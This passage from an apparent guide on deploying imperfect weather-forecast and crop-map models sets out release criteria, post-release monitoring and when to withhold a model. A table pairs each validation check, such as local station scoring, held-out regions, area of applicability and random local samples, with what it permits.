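On balance, an imperfect model is worth releasing if it is more accurate than what its users already know, if they get probabilities or error margins, and if a person can overrule it. The standard should be much higher when software acts on the output automatically, for example by making insurance payments based on a yield map, because nobody may notice an error before a family goes without money.

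### What each check permits

A model that passes every check can still fail later when its inputs change. The East African correction was trained on an older version of ECMWF's ensemble, which moved to a finer grid in June 2023. ECMWF also replaced one of the network's input variables, so the team had to retrain without it. Whoever releases a product should name someone to watch for such changes and decide in advance which result would lead to its withdrawal.

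When the checks disagree, measurements from the target region should be given the most weight. The thresholds depend on the decision, so the table gives the comparison to make instead of a fixed score.

| Check | What a good result permits | What to monitor after release | When to withhold or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast scored against independent local stations | Release for the seasons, areas and days ahead that passed | Skill at the same stations each season; changes to the source model | Skill is no better than climatology, even after recalibration: send climatology |
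| Forecast scored only against a reanalysis or satellite product | Use by trained forecasters alongside other forecasts | New gauges in the places where people use the forecast | Different reference products disagree on whether it beats climatology |
| Held-out region test | A local pilot, if the model beats a simple baseline in each left-out region | Crop shares or average yields against official figures | It does worse than the national average or the existing map: use those |
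| Model confidence | Choosing which images or areas to check first | Sudden changes in average confidence, or one class taking over the map | High confidence never justifies release on its own |
| Area of applicability | Using the test score inside the area, if a field check finds no relation shift | The share of new inputs that fall outside it | Outside the area: mask the map for automated uses and add a warning for human readers |
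| Random local sample | Publishing corrected totals with their margins; using the map for single fields only if it is accurate enough there | A new sample when crops, seasons or satellite inputs change | The lower end of the accuracy margin is below what the decision needs |
| Model trained on local labels | Replacing the imported model, if it wins on separate local test fields | Accuracy in a later year and in districts without training fields | It cannot beat the existing product: keep that product and collect more labels |
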